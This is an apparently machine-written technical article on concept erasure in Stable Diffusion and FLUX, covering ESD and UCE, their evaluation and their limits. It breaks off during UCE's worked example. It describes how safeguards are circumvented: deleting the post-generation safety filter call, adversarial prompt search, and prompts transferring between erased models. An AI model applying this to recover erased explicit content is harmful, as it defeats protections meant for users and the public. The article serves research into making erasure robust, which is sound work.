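# Concept erasure in text-to-image models: how ESD and UCE work, how adversarial prompts defeat them, and how attacks transfer between them

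## How a text-to-image model uses words, and why concepts are erased from it

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity, church buildings or a particular painter's style. The developer changes some of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and leaves most of the model as it was. Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion (SD), whose code and weights have been publicly available since 2022. Researchers have usually tested two methods from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model away from a concept, while Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly edits the layers that process the prompt. After either treatment, a plain request for the erased concept usually fails, but a prompt assembled by a search program often succeeds because of how the model uses words to produce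 an image.

### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. At each step, a network estimates which part of its input is noise, the program subtracts some of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result becomes the input of the next step. The process takes many steps because predicting all the noise at once would be far too hard (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Latent Diffusion*). Experiments on Stable Diffusion commonly use 25 to 50 steps.

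To train the network, the developers take an image with its caption, add a known dose of noise, and adjust the weights until the network's estimate comes close to the noise they added. In symbols, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the encoded caption and $\theta$ the weights. The network's output, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, is the noise prediction. Erasure methods and attacks alike take effect by changing this quantity.

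The image in the formula is compressed. According to the figures in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that published version 1, an autoencoder shrinks a 512-by-512-pixel picture to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell, a forty-eighth of the original data. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

A separate part of the model, the text encoder, processes the prompt. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. It then combines these vectors, so the output vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" is next to it. Both the input and output vectors are called embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version used in most erasure experiments, the encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion's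 developers left CLIP unchanged while they trained the rest of the model.

Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe as the place where tokens acquire visual meaning. Each such layer holds two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and multiplies every text embedding $c_i$ by both:

$$k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i$$

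The first product is the token's key and the second its value. Each region of the half-formed image supplies a vector of its own, the query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and passes on the sum of the values, weighted accordingly:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}(q k^{\top})$$

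A word's key determines where in the picture it has an effect, and its value determines what it adds there. With "a dog outside a church", the regions where a building is forming match the key for "church" and take in its value. UCE changes only the two matrices that produce the keys and values.

Words enter a text-to-image model through its cross-attention layers, but other layers also help draw what the words name. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ESD, compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while other layers helped form the car in both cases. An edit that breaks the link between a word and its picture may therefore leave the model able to draw the same thing from another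 input.

One more mechanism matters, because ESD turns it round. A model that simply followed its noise prediction would follow the prompt rather loosely. Developers tighten the fit with classifier-free guidance: during training they leave out the text some of the time (10% for SD 1.4), so that the same network also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. At generation time the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

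$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

The bracket is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. At 7.5, a common setting, it goes seven and a half times as far in the same direction. Putting a minus sign before the bracket moves the image away from the text, which is called negative guidance. Schramowski and colleagues used this in their safety method, Safe Latent Diffusion, which computes a third prediction from a written list of unwanted content and steers away from it while the image forms.

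### Why developers turned to the weights

Stable Diffusion can draw explicit images because its training set contained many of them. The set came from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION's compilers labelled potentially inappropriate images but did not remove them, and neither did the makers of Stable Diffusion. CompVis warned that a model trained on this data was not fit for products without further safety mechanisms. A list of forbidden words would do little to prevent nudity, because the model also produces it when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Schramowski and colleagues gave the model one short, ambiguous prompt for each of 50 countries and generated 100 images per country. On average, 35% of the images contained explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was more than 75%. They attribute the pattern to the training pictures.

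The first release included a filter that inspects each finished image and returns a black rectangle if it finds something explicit. The filter compares the image with a hard-coded set of concepts, which the developers intentionally kept hidden, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a note in the model's repository. Hiding the concepts did little to protect the filter, because it is a separate piece of code that runs after the model generates the image, and anyone who has the code can delete the call to it. Schramowski and colleagues went to lexica.art, a public image site, tried prompts that they knew would trigger the filter, and got the images, apparently without restriction.

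The filter was also unreliable. The red-teaming project *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) found that it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe, though those images included violence and other content it was hardly designed to detect. Schramowski and colleagues chose not to use the filter in their measurements because it raised too many false alarms.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 from scratch on filtered data. It used a strict setting, removing images that LAION's classifier gave even a modest score for being unsafe. Gandikota and colleagues say that training the model took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), but they cite the model card for version 1, where CompVis lists that figure. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 200,000. Either way, retraining takes too much computation to repeat for each new unwanted concept.

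The filtering only half worked. On a standard set of 4,703 test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from SD 1.4 and 417 from SD 2.0, a fall of 48%. Filtering may not explain the whole fall, since SD 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Users also reported that SD 2.0 produced worse images, and some blamed the missing data.

Steering during generation, as in Safe Latent Diffusion, takes very little computation by comparison, but a user who runs the model at home can leave it out, just as they can remove a filter. Editing the weights is appealing because it takes minutes or hours, needs no new pictures, and leaves no separate component to switch off. When Gandikota and colleagues presented ESD, they wrote that a user could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, but later work soon refuted this claim.

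### How researchers count

Testing whether a concept has been erased requires prompts and a way to decide what an image shows. Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) is a set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from users of image generators. The prompts cover seven categories, from hate and violence to sexual content, and many of them don't mention anything objectionable. I2P is therefore useful for testing whether a model produces nudity that the prompt didn't request, but it is a weak test of what a determined user could obtain.

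Researchers usually check for nudity with NudeNet, an open-source detector that finds covered or exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. For objects, they mostly use Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection: cassette player, chain saw, church, English springer, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball, parachute and tench (a fish). Gandikota and colleagues generated 500 images per class and classified them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. An image counts as showing the object if the classifier's top prediction is the class in the prompt.

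Before any erasure, SD 1.4 passes this test 78.2% of the time on average, ranging from 99.6% for French horns to 15.6% for cassette players. An attack that brings the rate for erased cassette players back to 15% has therefore recovered the concept almost fully. For nudity, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that NudeNet flags between 63% and 89% of the images from unerased SD 1.4, depending on which of four sets of adversarial prompts is used. A recovery rate, the share of images or prompts in which a detector finds the erased concept again, should therefore be compared with the unerased model's rate rather than with 100%.

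It also needs the detector's settings, including the confidence at which a detection counts, for which there is no agreed value. *Prompting4Debugging* (Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) use 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* goes up to 0.8 to offset false alarms. *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6 for its scores but a more cautious 0.2 for censoring its illustrations, so some pictures that count as safe appear partly covered.

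The choice of body parts makes at least as much difference. *Beyond Text Prompts* lists nine exposed parts, including feet, armpits and the belly, so a picture of someone on a beach can count as nudity. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) scored one set of images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model with no erasure applied, under two lists at the same threshold of 0.6. The score was 19.65% with a strict list, confined to explicit nudity, and 51.58% with a permissive one. A score of 20% after erasure would therefore be a cut of about three fifths under the permissive list but no improvement under the strict one.

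Which body parts are counted also affects comparisons between methods. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks its I2P detections down by body part. For its own base model, which is not Stable Diffusion, 711 of the 1,042 detections are armpits, bellies or feet. In the same breakdown, UCE has 646 detections and ESD-u, the variant of ESD meant for nudity, has 296, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Without armpits, bellies and feet, UCE has 358 and ESD-u has 91, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1.

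Papers also differ in what they count as a success. Gandikota and colleagues generated one image for each I2P prompt. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten, and counted only exposed genitalia as nudity. Chin and colleagues generated three and called a prompt problematic if any of the three was unsafe, which raises the figure considerably. If each image had an independent 30% chance of showing nudity, a prompt would succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. Before the attack, Chin and colleagues also removed every prompt that already got past the erased model and every prompt that produced nothing unsafe in the unerased one. For ESD this left 361 of 854 nudity prompts. This selection makes sense for measuring what an attack adds, but the resulting percentage doesn't describe I2P as a whole.

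NudeNet produces both false alarms and misses. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that in one test NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from a model under attack, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. The stricter check favours the paper's own erasure method, but false alarms on bare skin are a familiar complaint. Misses get less attention. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual review in which a nudity detector missed 21.06% of the cases in one collection of pictures chosen for their clear nudity and 24.78% in another.

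Two papers can report different results for the same method even when they share much the same team, prompts and detector. The ESD paper reports that ESD-u cut nudity on I2P by 83%, while Gandikota and colleagues' UCE paper, a few months later, gives 64%. Neither paper explains the difference. It is safest to compare figures only within one table. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) states that its thresholds, lists of body parts and even versions of NudeNet change from benchmark to benchmark to match earlier work, so only methods in the same table are evaluated the same way.

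### What the attacker has to work with

An attack's success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the erased model's weights and can compute how each small change to the input alters the noise prediction. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those weights and must work from the model's outputs or from a similar model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they use access to the diffusion network, so an attack that uses only the public CLIP encoder counts as black-box. The survey considers white-box access rare in the real world, which is true when a company serves images through a website but less true when anyone can download the model, the case ESD was meant for.

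A white-box attack on one model can serve as a black-box attack on another if its prompts transfer, meaning they work on both. Suppose a researcher erases churches from one copy of SD 1.4 with ESD and from another with UCE. She uses the ESD copy's weights to search for prompts that bring churches back, and 50 of her 100 attempts succeed. She then tries those 50 prompts on the UCE copy, whose weights she has never used, and 30 of them work there too. Her transfer rate is 60% if she divides by the 50 prompts that worked on the first model, as Chin and colleagues do, and 30% if she divides by all 100 attempts.

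## Erased Stable Diffusion: fine-tuning the model away from a concept

ESD changes the weights of Stable Diffusion so that including a concept's name in a prompt steers the image away from that concept. Negative guidance can do the same during image generation, but a user can switch it off. ESD uses negative guidance only during training, to compute the predictions that the edited model learns to copy. The developer needs to supply only the concept's name, not images.

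### From the goal to the training target

Gandikota and colleagues start from two probabilities under the original model. $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ is the probability of producing the image $x$, and $P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the label $c$, say "nudity", fits that image. They want the new model to produce an image less often the better the label fits it:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

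The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the concept is erased. Suppose the original model produces two images equally often, and the label fits the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.09. The new model should produce the second image ten times as often as the first when $\eta = 1$, and a thousand times as often when $\eta = 3$.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a real picture, but a diffusion model doesn't need them. It uses only the gradient of the log-probability, which is the direction of small change that most increases a noisy image's probability. Tweedie's formula shows that the noise prediction equals this gradient multiplied by a factor that is constant at any given step.

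The derivation therefore takes logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$, and $P(c)$ disappears from the gradient because it is the same for every image. This leaves

$$\nabla \log P_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log P_{\text{old}}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\text{old}}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\text{old}}(x)\right]$$

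Putting the matching noise prediction in place of each gradient gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights. The term in brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction, as in classifier-free guidance, but here it is subtracted instead of added. To visualise this difference, Gandikota and colleagues took it at step 10 of 50, multiplied it by ten and decoded it as an image. The images showed recognisable features of the concept or style in the prompt.

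A noise prediction is a grid of numbers, and the formula applies to each of them separately. If the original model predicts 0.2 at one position without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", the prompt adds 0.3. At $\eta = 1$ the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, and at $\eta = 3$ it is $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. At $\eta = 0$ the target would be 0.2, so the prompt would have no effect.

Classifier-free guidance then magnifies the edit during image generation. If the edited model predicts −0.1 for "nudity" and still predicts 0.2 without a prompt, guidance at the usual scale of 7.5 gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.1 - 0.2) = -2.05$. The original model gives $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. Even the weakest setting in the ESD paper, $\eta = 1$, therefore pushes the image far from the concept.

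The formula for $P_{\text{new}}$ sets a goal for every image the model might produce, whatever the prompt, but ESD trains only the model's response to the prompt $c$. Its response to any other input depends on how far the weight changes carry over.

### One training step

ESD starts with two identical copies of the denoising network. One stays frozen with the original weights $\theta^*$, and training updates the weights $\theta$ of the other.

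Each step begins with the trainable copy. Starting from random noise and using the prompt "nudity", it removes noise for part of the usual number of steps and stops at a partly formed image, $z_t$. The program gives $z_t$ to the frozen copy twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two predictions into the target. The trainable copy then makes its own prediction for $z_t$ with the prompt, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference:

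$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

In the numerical example, the trainable copy starts by predicting 0.5, like the original, so at $\eta = 1$ its prediction must fall by 0.6 to reach −0.1. Gandikota and colleagues repeat the step 1,000 times, with one image each time and a small learning rate.

Because the model makes its own training images, the developer doesn't have to collect examples of the thing to be erased, which is an advantage when that thing is pornography. But this slows training because, as *GEM* points out, the program must run part of the image generator before every update.

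### Which layers to train

The same target has different effects depending on which weights ESD trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, while ESD-u trains only the other layers, which help form an object whether or not the prompt names it. The number at the end of a name is the strength, so ESD-u-3 means ESD-u with $\eta = 3$.

ESD-x suits erasing a named artistic style, because people usually ask for a painter's style by name and the developer wants to leave other painters' styles alone. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features. Erasing it with ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named Van Gogh.

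A user study tested this on five modern artists and art series. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a sixth image was by the same artist. Imitations from the unedited model scored 3.21 on average. After ESD-x erased that artist, the score fell to 1.12. When ESD-x erased a different artist, the imitations still scored 2.92, so the damage to other styles was small.

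Nudity needs a broader edit because Stable Diffusion often produces it when no word in the prompt asks for it. An edit that changed only how the model responds to the word "nudity" could leave such prompts working as before. Gandikota and colleagues compared the variants on the sexual category of I2P, using NudeNet and Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images. Together, the two detectors flagged 35% of the images from the unedited model, 23% after ESD-x-3 and 16% after ESD-u-1. ESD-u removed more even though its $\eta$ was a third as large.

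The choice of layers made less difference in a test by Kim, Jung and colleagues (*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, 2024). They generated 5,000 images from short prompts about the body, written for 50 countries, which produce much more nudity than I2P does. NudeNet found exposed body parts in 32.1% of the images from SD 1.4, 3.0% after ESD-x-3, 2.0% after ESD-u-1 and 0.5% after ESD-u-3. ESD-x probably did so well because these prompts, unlike many in I2P, contain a word close in meaning to "nudity" that the cross-attention layers can act on.

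ESD-x also changed ordinary images less than ESD-u did. Kim and colleagues generated images from 10,000 everyday captions and measured how different each looked from the original model's image for the same caption. On their scale, where 0 means no visible difference, ESD-x-3 scored 0.15, ESD-u-1 scored 0.21 and ESD-u-3 scored 0.22.

Their results also suggest that training towards a neutral target can be enough, without moving the model away from the concept. Their method trains the prediction for "nudity" towards the prediction without a prompt, much like ESD with $\eta = 0$. It changes only the cross-attention layers, yet it left exposed body parts in just 0.6% of the images. The comparison isn't a clean test of $\eta$, since the method also averages the weights during training and concentrates on the middle steps of image generation.

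### What the edit removed and what it damaged

Gandikota and colleagues ran their main nudity test on the I2P prompts. They counted 796 images with exposed body parts from SD 1.4 and 134 from ESD-u-1, about a third of their count for SD 2.0.

With Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, the combined detectors flagged only 6% of the images in the sexual category, against 8% for ESD-u-10, the most aggressive version of ESD. ESD achieved its result by changing only the model's weights.

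Raising $\eta$ removes more nudity but also degrades images of other subjects. To measure this, Gandikota and colleagues used nudity-erased models to generate 1,000 images of each of the ten Imagenette objects, then checked how often a classifier still recognised the object.

| Strength | Nudity removed | Fall in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 1$ | 83% | 7% |
| $\eta = 3$ | 88% | 14% |
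| $\eta = 10$ | 92% | 34% |

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 roughly halves the nudity that remains, from 17% of the original amount to 8%, but makes the damage to objects almost five times as large. The choice of $\eta$ therefore affects the results of most later papers that test "ESD" on nudity, and readers can infer little about one strength from a figure for another.

General image quality changed in a similar way. The usual measure is FID, the statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, where lower is better. On 30,000 everyday captions, FID was 14.50 for SD 1.4, 13.68 for ESD-u-1 and 17.27 for ESD-u-3. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the small improvement at $\eta = 1$ may come from the reference photographs, which contain no nudity. Kim and colleagues, using 10,000 captions, found that FID instead rose slightly at $\eta = 1$, from 16.64 to 17.03, and reached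 18.50 at $\eta = 3$.

Erasing nudity also affected other kinds of unsafe content, though unevenly. In the harassment category of I2P, the share of images that the combined detectors flagged fell from 34% to 16% after ESD-u-1. For violence it fell only from 43% to 37%.

To test object erasure, Gandikota and colleagues trained ten ESD-u models, each with one Imagenette class erased, and prompted each model for all ten classes. The table shows the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the requested object, sorted from least to most complete erasure.

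| Erased class | That class, before | That class, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| Tench | 78.4 | 9.6 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Gas pump | 75.4 | 8.6 | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| English springer | 92.5 | 6.2 | 76.6 | 62.6 |
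| Chain saw | 66.0 | 6.0 | 79.6 | 68.2 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 76.1 | 65.6 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 | 0.6 | 85.1 | 64.5 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |

The averages include two failures, church and parachute, without which the average for the erased classes would be about 6%. The church model still produced a recognisable church more than half the time when given a plain, non-adversarial prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD sometimes removes only the distinctive details of a large concept, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes. A classifier may then understate what survives, because it could miss a parachute without ribs that a person would still recognise.

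The fall from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other classes is substantial, since the fine-tuning was not meant to erase them. Erasing French horns was the most complete and damaged other classes the most, while erasing churches was the least complete and damaged them the least. With only ten classes, this pattern may be partly chance, but it fits the trade-off that Gandikota and colleagues describe between erasing a whole class of object and leaving the others intact.

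### The claim that the edit is permanent

In the abstract of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues state that the method removes concepts permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they claim only that users cannot *easily* circumvent the erasure, and on their project page they call it "not easy to circumvent". They nevertheless conclude that developers could safely distribute the edited weights.

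"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" argues that ESD, unlike a filter or guidance, has no separate part that a user can delete. This is true, but it rules out only one way of getting the concept back. A user with the weights can still search for an unusual input that produces the concept, or train the model further on pictures of it.

Gandikota and colleagues tested neither. The I2P prompts were not written to defeat ESD, and the object tests used one plain sentence containing the class name. These experiments are good evidence of how an erased model responds to normal use.

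The paper comes closest to testing circumvention in an appendix experiment with synonyms. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", one at a time, and then generated 100 images from prompts that named the tower. The tower appeared in 79 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models. Gandikota and colleagues took this as evidence that ESD acts on the meaning of a phrase and doesn't overfit to its exact words.

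The edit carried over to words that were not in the training prompt, but about half of the images still showed the tower. An attacker would also work in the opposite direction, looking for another way to name the concept after the developer has erased the obvious name. Gandikota and colleagues mention that they tried this too, with similar results, but give no figures. If "similar" means that about half the images still showed the tower, a handful of simple paraphrases would already have partly circumvented the erasure. Other researchers went much further and recovered erased concepts with learned embeddings, which are input vectors found by optimisation.

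### ESD on newer models

Gandikota and colleagues designed ESD for a network that predicts noise and has separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models instead use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction from noise to the finished image. They also process text and image together in joint attention layers, so the division between ESD-x and ESD-u has no direct counterpart.

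Some researchers have concluded that ESD cannot work on flow-matching models. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) argue that ESD is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because ESD relies on a fixed schedule of noise levels, whereas the newer model's schedule adapts to the input. However, they did not test ESD on Stable Diffusion 3. They were studying offensive words written inside images, and they ran ESD only on SD 1.4, which can barely write legible words with or without the edit. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) similarly leaves ESD out of its FLUX experiments because ESD works on predicted noise, while flow-matching models predict vector fields.

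The second objection has a simple mathematical answer. In flow matching, a partly formed image is a blend of noise $\epsilon$ and a finished image $z$, so that $z_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t z$. The velocity is $z - \epsilon$, which equals $(z_t - \epsilon)/t$. Anyone who knows $z_t$ and $t$ can therefore convert a velocity prediction into a noise prediction and back. Using velocities in the ESD formula gives

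$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[v_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - v_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right] = \frac{z_t - \epsilon_{\text{target}}}{t}$$

which is the old target in different units. The conversion holds at every noise level, so a change of schedule doesn't invalidate the target either, though it may change which settings train well.

*GEM* uses this velocity version and shows that ESD runs on the newer models, but with very uneven results. On FLUX.1 dev, which has 12 billion weights, the researchers trained a small add-on of about 7.5 million weights for 500 updates, which took 32 minutes on one high-end processor. For the nudity prompts in I2P, the share of images that NudeNet flagged fell only from 20.2% to 17.6%. For plain requests for nudity, it fell from 77 images in 100 to 56.

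The same version of ESD worked well on a cartoon character. After the researchers erased Stitch, the blue alien from a Disney film, he appeared in none of 100 images from FLUX.1 dev and 6 of 100 from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Before the edit, he had appeared in every image from both models. Three other cartoon characters remained recognisable in 92% of the images on FLUX and 83% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The target evidently works on flow-matching models when the concept is narrow and has its own name. Nudity is a broader concept without such a name. The add-on also changed only the queries and keys in some of the attention layers, a much narrower edit than ESD-u makes in SD 1.4, which may explain part of the weak result on nudity.

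Results on FLUX.1 Schnell, a faster member of the family, are also poor. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) reports that ESD reduced the number of exposed body parts on I2P from 602 to 419, or 30%. For the ten Imagenette objects, the erased class and the other nine both kept 55% of their original accuracy. On SD 1.4, by the same calculation from the original figures, the erased class kept 16% and the others 81%.

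The guidance scale in this experiment put ESD at a disadvantage. It was set to 1, the default for FLUX.1 Schnell, at which the program uses the prediction for the prompt unchanged, without the magnification that helps ESD on SD 1.4. Both *GEM* and *FlowErase-RL* also introduce their own methods and include ESD for comparison, so there was little reason to look for the layers and strength that would suit it best. Their figures show how ESD performs after a straightforward adaptation, and a more careful one might do better.

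Erasing several concepts together weakens the effect further. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, used ESD to remove twelve concepts from FLUX.1 Schnell at once: nudity, an artist's style and a set of objects. The count of exposed body parts fell by only 20%, from 602 to 482.

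## Unified Concept Editing: a direct edit to the layers that read the prompt

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) erases a concept without training. The developer specifies which keys and values the model should produce for certain words, and a formula gives the weights that come closest to producing them. ESD instead adjusts the weights a thousand times to move the model's noise predictions towards a target. Gandikota and colleagues report that a UCE edit takes less than a minute, even when it covers many concepts.

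UCE changes only $W_k$ and $W_v$, the matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values. SD 1.4 has 32 of these matrices, two in each of its 16 cross-attention layers, and together they hold 2.2% of the denoising network's weights. They process only text, so an edited word gets the same new keys and values at every step and in every picture.

### Two earlier editing methods

UCE builds on TIME, a method that Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov introduced in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). TIME changes a model's defaults for details the prompt leaves out. For example, Stable Diffusion draws red roses when the prompt doesn't specify a color. To make blue the default, the developer supplies two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". TIME then changes the matrices so that "roses" in the first prompt produces nearly the same keys and values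 that "roses" in the second prompt produced before the edit. This works because the text encoder has already mixed some of the meaning of "blue" into the embedding of "roses" in the second prompt.

A penalty on every change to the matrices limits the side effects, but many remain. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as making dogs green by default. The edited prompt gave the intended result in 88% of images, up from 10.5% before the edit, and related prompts, such as "a puppy", did so in 69%. Prompts for similar things that the edit should not have changed, such as "a cat", gave their usual result in only 68% of images, down from 90%. A heavier penalty preserves the results for prompts like "a cat" better but makes the edit less likely to affect prompts like "a puppy". The penalty applies equally to all changes, so the developer can't use it to protect a particular concept, such as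 cats.

MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts thousands of new facts into a language model while trying to preserve the old ones. Nobody has a list of everything a model has stored, so MEMIT uses a sample of text to estimate which inputs the model normally handles, and tries to keep its outputs for those inputs the same. On one set of factual questions, GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, gave the new answer 96.7% of the time after 10,000 edits. UCE applies this approach to image models and lets the developer name the concepts to protect.

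### The objective and its solution

Let $W$ be any one of the key or value matrices and $W_{\text{old}}$ its original version. The developer makes two lists. The edit list $E$ contains the embeddings $c_i$ of the concepts to change, each paired with a replacement embedding $c_i^*$. The preservation list $P$ contains the embeddings $c_j$ of concepts that should stay as they are. UCE chooses the $W$ that minimises

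$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert_F^2$$

The first sum is small when each edited concept produces the output that its replacement produced before the edit. The second is small when the protected concepts keep their old outputs. The last term, the regulariser, sums the squared changes to the matrix's entries, weighted by $\lambda$.

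The main text of the UCE paper gives only the two sums. Its appendix adds the regulariser in an equivalent form, by also preserving the output for each coordinate axis of the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) writes the regulariser as a separate term, as here, and puts an adjustable weight on the second sum.

The regulariser ensures that exactly one matrix is best. Without it, infinitely many matrices usually fit the two lists equally well. An embedding in SD 1.4 consists of 768 numbers, so ten listed embeddings determine what the matrix does in at most ten of 768 independent directions.

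Every term is a squared error, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem. At the minimum the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*)\, c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} (W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j)\, c_j^{\top} + \lambda (W - W_{\text{old}}) = 0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ and solving gives

$$W = W_{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda I \Big) \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top} + \lambda I \Big)^{-1}$$

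The term $\lambda I$ makes the second bracket invertible. The two brackets differ only in their first sums, so if every replacement were the same as the original, the brackets would cancel and leave $W_{\text{old}}$. If the preservation list is empty, the formula is TIME's. If the list instead covers most of what the model has learned, solving for the change in $W$ gives MEMIT's formula.

The brackets contain only text embeddings, which are the same for every layer, so UCE multiplies all 32 matrices by the same 768-by-768 matrix. The edited model behaves exactly as if its layers were unchanged and every text embedding passed through one fixed linear transformation before reaching them.

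Gandikota and colleagues distinguish two kinds of edit by the replacement they use. In erasing, the replacement is another concept, so an artist's name might produce the keys and values of "art". In moderation, which they use for nudity, the replacement is the empty prompt. If a concept's name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement. The same formula can also reduce bias. For "doctor", the replacement can be the original embedding plus chosen amounts of the embeddings for different genders or races.

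Moderation is a milder goal than ESD's. ESD trains the model to move away from nudity when the prompt contains the word, whereas moderation gives the word about as much effect as an empty prompt, so the rest of the prompt determines the image. If the other words tend to produce nudity by themselves, the edit does not steer the image away from it.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers and that the old matrix is the identity, which returns every input unchanged. Let "church" be $e_1 = (1,0,0)$, "house" $e_2 = (0,1,0)$ and "bicycle" $e_3 = (0,0,1)$. The developer redirects "church" to "house", puts "house" on the preservation list, leaves "bicycle" off both lists and sets $\lambda = 0.5$. The formula gives

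$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 & 0 \\ 2/3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

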